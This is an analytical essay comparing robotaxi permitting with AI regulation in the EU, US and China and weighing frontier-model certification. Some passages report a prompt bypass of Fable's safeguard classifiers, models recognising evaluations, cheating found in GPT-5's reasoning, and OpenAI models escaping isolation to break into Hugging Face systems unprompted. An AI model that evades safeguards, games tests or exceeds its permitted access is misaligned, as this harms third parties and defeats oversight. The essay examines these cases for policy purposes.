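York is the simplest case. The car hasn't changed, so there is no reason to repeat its braking tests. But York has narrow medieval streets and crowds of tourists, and a car that drives well in Leeds might spend much of the day stuck behind pedestrians. The Vehicle Certification Agency would assess the driving, and York's licensing authority would decide whether it wanted the service.

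If a new company takes over the fleet, the car and the streets stay the same, but the company might have fewer mechanics, or one remote assistant for fifty cars where the old company had one for ten. The regulator would have to assess the new company from the beginning. If the service kept its permit holder and replaced only the firm that oversees the journeys, the permit might survive, because the Act allows different companies to hold the licence and the permit. DVSA would still have to consider whether its original reasons for granting the permit still applied.

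Software is the hardest part to assign to a particular approval. An update might affect every journey in both cities, but the Department for Transport has not set a threshold for when an update should require a new authorisation, and has so far only asked for views. The developer must make sure that the car still passes the self-driving test, but may also be the first to judge whether a change matters.

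An update could also change the service that the local authority agreed to. Suppose new software makes the cars more cautious, so they wait longer at junctions. Collisions might fall while bus delays rose. The update would not need Leeds's consent, because the official guidance leaves vehicle changes to the national agencies. If the delays became serious, DVSA could suspend or restrict the permit, but only after the buses had been late for some time. By contrast, if the company wanted to add ten identical cars, DVSA would have to ask for local consent again.

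A layered scheme saves work if each change reopens only the approvals whose reasons it affects. That is easy for a new city or a new company, since each has its own approval. It is much harder for new software, which can affect how well a car drives, how much traffic it holds up and how much help it needs from the operator. New weights for an AI model present the same problem, because they may change how the model behaves in every setting that uses it.

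### Vetoes, duplication and delay

Critics of local consent argue that a single authority can keep out a vehicle that national experts have found safe. They can cite London, where TfL warned in April that no current autonomous vehicle met its standards for carrying fare-paying passengers, while the government was hurrying to launch services that year (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*). Because England has 263 authorities, a company could also face 263 views of what a good service looks like. And because local taxi drivers can vote, some refusals may have more to do with protecting their jobs than with street conditions.

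The rules limit this power. An authority must give written reasons, its silence counts as consent, and it need not carry out its own safety assessment. A service also affects the city whose roads it uses, in ways a national agency may overlook. San Francisco's fire officials had their own records of vehicles blocking their crews, but they had no vote.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the licensing power to pass to TfL, which already licenses the capital's taxis and private hire cars. The committee says TfL has only "one consenting opportunity" to influence a permit under the present scheme. The committee also heard evidence of cars hesitating, poor coordination with emergency services and trial vehicles that wheelchair users could not board.

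Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, replied for the government that a national agency can apply safety standards consistently and build up expertise. Existing taxi licences also fit driverless vehicles badly, because a hired car that can drive itself to its customer is hard to class as either car hire or a taxi. These are good reasons to decide safety nationally, but they don't explain why a city should have no power to set conditions. Because TfL can only approve or refuse an application, it may have to refuse a service it would have accepted with fewer cars if the company won't amend its application in time. TfL's veto also has a gap, because companies could apply to run driverless food or shopping deliveries without its approval, as a witness quoted in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* pointed out.

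Duplication is a fair complaint about the pilot phase. Local authorities told the government they wanted to see vehicle test results, cyber security plans, criminal records and evidence of financial standing, most of which national agencies will already examine. An industry group asked for an application process that avoids repeating other regimes. The government replied that passenger permits will focus on matters such as accessibility, punctuality and passenger protection once other licences cover vehicle safety. It has also promised an integrated scheme for companies responsible for both the driving and the operation. Some overlap will remain because both roles require good repute and sound finances, but a shared file could remove most of the extra paperwork.

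Robotaxis in London are behind schedule, but the cause of the delay is harder to establish. The government had promised them by spring 2026. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, but with a human driver in every car. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported the next day that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. The launch involved 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in the city.

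Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame because it had not produced the guidelines companies needed. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, interviewed people at TfL and the companies and also found other causes, including disputes inside TfL and the limits of the technology. In October, the Transport Committee noted that TfL had still given no date for its guidance. The six-week limit does not help because it begins only when DVSA makes a formal request, and a company has little reason to apply before it knows what TfL will accept.

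Short permits could cause further delay, because a company with a 12-month pilot permit may have to start preparing its renewal within months of its first ride. One bus or coach operator told the government that the five-year maximum was reasonable given the investment a company has to recover, and a private hire operator noted that water and energy licences often have no end date. The Department for Transport has reduced this problem. If a company applies for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires, the old permit stays valid until DVSA decides, up to the five-year limit. Of the 137 people and organisations that answered the question, 63% supported short first permits, including most of the developers and local authorities. Several wanted the regulator to look again when the first permit ended, because the technology might be very different by then.

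## What do present AI rules examine?

No country yet regulates AI with all the layers that Britain is building for robotaxis. The European Union has rules for both models and systems but seldom makes companies wait for permission. China requires companies to get permission before they offer a service to the public. The United States has no federal licensing law for AI, but in the summer of 2026 its government influenced when two leading developers could sell their newest models, and to whom.

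### Two layers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for models and systems. The model duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into products. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

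Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, so the duties can cover small but capable models. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not from these.

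A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. This is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval, except that the AI Act lets the developer choose many of the tests. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would not reach weights people had already downloaded. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

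The rules at the system layer depend on what the AI is for. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, or if it forms part of a product already subject to outside safety checks, such as a lift or a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

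For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national government. Many products also need one because existing product law requires it. The system layer therefore combines self-certification with prior approval by testing organisations rather than government departments.

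The EU's model layer is already working, but most of its system layer does not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even when both layers apply, they will treat the hospital, the bank and the hobbyist from the earlier example very differently. The hospital's software, which suggests drug doses, would probably count as a medical device and need a notified body's certificate. The bank's software would be high-risk if it were used to decide who could borrow, but an agent that moves customers' money is not on the high-risk list. The hobbyist uses the model privately and has no duties as a user.

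The hospital would not need a licence either. A single conformity assessment covers the system as its provider sells it to every customer with the same intended use. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it, and some must assess its effects on people's rights. But no inspector has to visit the hospital before doctors start using the system, so the Act's second layer is closer to type approval of a finished product than to a deployment licence.

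### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models cover one kind of danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. Security agencies must develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model".

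The EU's threshold is based on training compute, while the American order uses a direct test for a dangerous ability. Developers can plan for a secret test less easily than they can count FLOP, so the order lets them ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered.

The order also provides for a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", so the government's review could start well before the public launch. Developers would work with the government to choose these partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

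The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or existing statutory power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also said that the order does not establish licensing. It warned that developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

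But the denial applies only to that section. A later clause preserves all powers that government departments hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which the department used ten days later.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

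Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model.

The requirement applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

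Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and warned that the same standard would halt almost all new releases. But it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear process set out in law.

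According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But a weak point in Fable's safeguards matters more than one in Haiku's, because Fable's safeguards keep its users from accessing the hacking skills of Mythos. The government had some reason to ask whether a minor bypass might lead to a serious one, although no tester had found a method that unlocked those skills broadly.

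The letter's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

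The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

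Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

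### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved the model".

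OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos, it opened a limited preview for partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

CAISI then tested further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026). The model went on general release on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary in the weeks before.

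A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to staff from leading AI companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, though the framework is not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

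Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of government would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

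Besides testing the model, these precautions cover how the company looks after it, which vehicle regulators would deal with through an operator licence. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. A test of an early version might miss abilities or safeguards that the developer added later.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, so the immediate risk may have been smaller. But Anthropic could switch off its hosted models within hours, which is impossible with downloaded copies. A check before release would therefore matter more for an open model that reached the threshold than for any closed model, and the framework would not provide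 one.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank often critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. It calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

Anthropic faced a licence requirement between 12 and 30 June. The Commerce Department's letter was legally binding and used the word "licence". But it arrived three days after the launch and applied to only one company, so it worked more like a product recall that was later lifted.

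OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it held back a product it wanted to sell widely until government testers had finished, much as a licence applicant would. Fear of a similar export order may have influenced the company, but it is unlikely to explain all of the delay, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

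The August framework is the weakest evidence for the think tank's claim, because a developer can refuse to join without breaking any rule. Whether it could refuse in practice depends on how the Commerce Department would respond, and the department has not committed to a response. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, but nobody outside the government yet knows whether the system will be permanent.

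Such a system would normally have a published standard, a way to apply and a duty to give reasons for a refusal. As far as the public can see, the American arrangements have none of these, which leaves officials with wide discretion. A competitor could not look up the standard that Fable met on 30 June.

Officials first approved recipients, then products. For Mythos, Lutnick cleared a list of organisations in a letter of 26 June. For GPT-5.6, the government approved the first users and later accepted a general release. For Fable, it considered the product itself. CyberScoop reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that it does not approve models.

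Fable and Mythos contain the same model, so a certificate for the weights alone would have covered both or neither. The government instead judged the systems and their users, accepting Mythos for selected organisations and Fable for anyone because of its filters. It was still involved in choosing users after the export controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos.

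None of this was a deployment licence of the kind a bank or hospital might need. The passages that Axios and Semafor quote from the June letter identify who may receive Mythos, but they set no limits on the tools recipients can connect to it and no requirements for who supervises it. An approved power company could presumably use Mythos to look for flaws in an old copy of its software, or connect it directly to the live control system. The second use is far more dangerous, but a list of recipients does not distinguish between them.

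### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have required developers to disclose information rather than seek permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and disclosing how far outside evaluators were involved.

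Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No state official has to approve a model or a safety framework. A developer could publish a poor framework and follow it without breaking this part of the law.

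New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has also turned to disclosure and incident reports.

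These laws mainly examine the developer's conduct. A regulator can compare what the developer promised with what it did, and use incident reports to spot problems that several developers share. The hospital and the bank have no duties under the California and New York laws unless they develop frontier models themselves.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill in Congress. The Center for American Progress describes it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of the problems that the summer exposed. The think tank wants clear requirements for frontier models and a temporary power to restrict them, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluations before deployment. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January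 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Filing in China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules do not apply to research or to models that a company uses only internally.

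Despite its name, "filing" works in practice like prior approval. The provider submits documents and test results to the regulator's local office, which can also test the service, and waits for the filing to go through before launching the service publicly. Under the first technical standard for these assessments, issued in 2024, a provider had to test the service on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

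The tests mainly examine the service's output, including whether it contains politically forbidden, discriminatory or false content. They provide much less evidence about whether the underlying model could break into a computer network. A good result also depends on filters and lists of blocked words, so it applies to the service, not to a copy of the model's weights running without them.

In China, a company that builds an app on a model that has already completed filing can usually use a simpler registration process with the regulator's local office. A carmaker can similarly use an approved part without having it tested again, but the app's developer may have changed the instructions and filters that helped the original service pass.

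Across these regimes, only a few companies have to wait for a decision before launch, and none of the rules requires a general licence for each place where a frontier model is used:

| Regime | What it examines | Must the company wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model layer | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act, system layer | High-risk systems, judged by their intended use | Only where a notified body must certify the system |
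| US Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Hacking ability of closed frontier models, and who gets early access | No, according to the government |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Two products built on one model, and who could receive them | Yes, until the government lifted the controls |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers' disclosures and incident reports | No |
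| Chinese filing | Generative AI services for the public | Yes, in practice |

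## What can a model certificate show?

None of these regimes issues a certificate for a frontier model alone. The case for issuing one relies on five claims about how companies build and share these models.

### The case for certifying the model

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American approval scheme, put the cost of the most capable models at more than $100 million each and predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2027. A regulator with a modest staff could therefore examine every new frontier model, though it could never visit every business that uses one. This advantage may not last, because better methods keep allowing smaller firms to build models with old abilities. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion had outperformed it. If a dangerous ability spread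 this way, a regulator that watched only the largest training runs would soon miss some of the models that had it.

One assessment would also serve every user. The hospital and the bank have no reason to each pay experts to find out whether the same weights could help someone make a pathogen. Evidence from use also becomes more valuable. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe that drug regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule.

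Some dangerous abilities are present in every copy of a model's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A hospital's copy would have this ability even if doctors only asked it about doses, and so would a stolen copy. But OpenAI adds that the model needs the right tools and access, so the danger also depends on the setting.

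Developers know much more about a model than their customers do. According to Carpenter and Ezell, companies that deploy a model often lack the expertise, money and confidential information to test it as thoroughly as its developer can. Even specialists depend on the developer's help. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, see confidential evidence for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves readers unable to check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. A regulator could have a legal right to such evidence. Developers would also have a reason to be candid, since they would need the same regulator's approval for their next model. Carpenter and Ezell think this incentive works well on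 drug companies, which make more of their profit from new products than from old ones.

In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked it, but no authority could stop people from using the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Dangerous abilities in the weights and irreversible releases would justify checking models even if there were hundreds of developers. The small number of developers and the shared assessment mainly make the checks affordable.

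### A scheme modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would examine the model but not the products that other companies build on it. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. The scheme would cover models whose developers plan to use more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, but the agency could also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

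| Phase | The developer | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses the project and reports how much compute it plans to use | Decides whether the scheme applies |
| Before training | Submits the design, timetable, capability forecasts, and safety and security plans | Checks the application, then grants or refuses permission to train |
| Training | Plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement | Monitors training and sets the requirements for deployment |
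| Compliance | Carries out the experiments | Verifies the results, then grants or refuses a certificate with conditions |
| After deployment | Follows the conditions and the safety instructions | Monitors the model and can order a recall |

Capability forecasts are the most unusual part of the application. The scheme would require a developer to predict, before training, how each checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) would score on a set of tests, with a margin for uncertainty. Such predictions are possible because a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly regularly as compute and data increase.

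The developer would have good reason to predict accurately, because it would pay for unnecessary precautions if its forecast was too high, and the regulator could halt the training if a checkpoint exceeded the forecast. The precautions would also need a "safety buffer" so that they could contain a model somewhat more capable than expected. *Certified Safe* concedes, though, that these forecasting methods may not predict abilities that appear suddenly.

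Before training, the regulator would also check whether the data centre could protect the weights, because someone could steal them as soon as training produced them. It might certify one site as secure against moderately skilled thieves and another as secure against a foreign state's hackers.

The second approval is harder to design. An aircraft regulator can require a wing to bear a certain load and then watch engineers apply it. For AI, the regulator and the developer would have to agree on a list of requirements that together make a model fit to deploy, and on an experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* counts both tasks among the main unsolved problems, so although it gives a detailed procedure for granting a certificate, it leaves open much of what the certificate would have to establish.

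Another argument in the proposal is that any regulator able to force a recall is effectively an approval regulator, because it controls what companies can sell. American car law is evidence against this, since NHTSA can order recalls even though carmakers certify their own vehicles.

### What drug regulators can take for granted

American drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. *Certified Safe* recounts that a company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The first laboratory to test the medicine for toxicity found the poison. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them.

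Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a similar system would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers.

Drug regulators benefit from conditions that took decades to develop. The product is a particular molecule. Companies are easy to identify and must register a drug before testing it on people, so the regulator knows that a trial is taking place. Selling a new drug secretly is hard, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. Researchers also know many of the ways a drug can cause harm. They can measure liver damage, for example, and run trials large enough to estimate how often it occurs.

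Frontier AI lacks several of these conditions, starting with a well-defined product. Developers, deployers and users can all fine-tune a model or put it inside new scaffolding, and either change may alter the risk. Conversely, a model with a new name may be almost identical to the previous one. Weights are easier to define than systems, because an inspector can identify them by comparing files. It is harder to know whether test results still apply after someone changes the weights or the system around them.

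Unknown kinds of harm are a more serious problem. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between cases where experts can list the possible harms but cannot estimate their probability, and cases where they cannot even complete the list. AI may involve both. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, does not fully solve this because testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Financial regulators made a similar mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

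The regulator would also need to see what developers were doing. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. Nobody watches AI developers so closely. Even drug companies often fail to keep their promises. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A small AI laboratory might never tell the regulator about its model, or might move abroad, although the firms that rent out computing power could probably detect a very large training run.

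Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they stress that this could change. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. It gained the power to review new drugs before sale in 1938, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs work until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this approach, the first really serious incident might be one from which society could not easily recover.

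Their objections are strongest against a certificate of general safety. A regulator can check for harms it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, without having a complete list of harms.

### What tests can miss

A brake has one job and a drug trial concerns a particular disease, but a general model has no single intended use that a regulator could test for safety. The regulator could measure how often the model recommends a wrong dose, though the result would depend on the questions, the patients' records and how the hospital presented them. A good score on American medical records might mean little in a Welsh hospital that uses different abbreviations, and it would be irrelevant to a bank using the same model.

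Tests for dangerous abilities are more widely useful, but they reveal only the abilities that testers draw out. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers have shown that it can. If it fails, they may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists trying not to underestimate models in this way among the practices that developers' policies share. Even careful testers may miss abilities that only a later technique will draw out. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step. It immediately improved the results of every sufficiently capable model, without any change to the weights.

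What a model can do also depends on how many copies work together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A regulator that had tested one agent for an afternoon would have learned little about what 10,000 could do in a few days.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Carpenter and Ezell discussed this concern in 2024, and OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model might learn to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test.

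Testers can look for this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to judge whether its own results were misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while models write reasoning that people can follow and that reflects what the models actually do.

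Models are also becoming too capable for the tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

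Long tasks are slow to calibrate, because testers need to know how long a person would take. One attempt at a 27-hour task would take a skilled programmer more than three working days. If the trend continued, testers would need tasks about ten times as long a year later, and one attempt would take nearly seven weeks.

Other tasks have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weak results may reassure a regulator for now, but the tests depend on human judgement, and two honest examiners might mark the same answer differently. A regulator would find it much harder to tell whether a model had subtly steered a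 research project in the wrong direction than whether an attempt to break into a computer had worked.

A time horizon is also a poor safety limit by itself. Succeeding half the time is a reasonable standard for a tool that helps programmers, but a hacker who can try a thousand times may need only one success.

### What a regulator could reasonably certify

One reply to these problems is to certify limits on capability rather than overall safety. The regulator might certify that skilled testers, with a stated set of tools, budget and number of attempts, could not get the model to produce a working attack on a power grid. The certificate would need a margin for better techniques, much like the safety buffer in *Certified Safe*. A hospital could not rely on it for doses, but would not have to test for cyberattacks.

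This works well for models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. When a model like Astra is found to have crossed the limit, the next question is what protection it needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the answer depends on the level of capability found. A model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity.

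A second option is to require a safety case, as the new UN rules do for automated driving. This lets a developer combine tests with other evidence, such as monitoring records, and puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a long-term goal. The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case also has to specify a use, so a developer cannot write one for everything a general model might do.

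The regulator could therefore attach conditions of use, as European authorities do with vehicle parts that are safe only in certain combinations. It might approve a model for hosted access only, with filters on and the most dangerous abilities limited to customers whose identity the developer has verified. OpenAI already restricts some capabilities this way, through its Daybreak programme for people who defend computer systems and its Rosalind programme for life scientists.

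Such conditions work best where the developer controls the servers, although even then the developer cannot easily tell whether a doctor reads each suggested dose before acting on it. Most conditions would be useless for open weights, so a certificate for an open model would have to be based on what the weights can do without external safeguards, including after someone fine-tunes them to remove their built-in safeguards.

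### Before training, staff use or release?

A certificate issued just before release can come too late, because models can do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

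The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A regulator that examined models only before release would never have seen it.

An earlier assessment would have less evidence to work with:

| Timing | What inspectors could examine | What could already have gone wrong |
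|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, forecasts, security and containment | Nothing involving this model |
| Before staff use | A working model and records of its training | Theft of the weights, or an escape during training or testing |
| Before release | The finished model, its safeguards and records of staff use | Leaks of company data or damage to company systems |

OpenAI revised its procedures after the July incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

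During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of this isolation.

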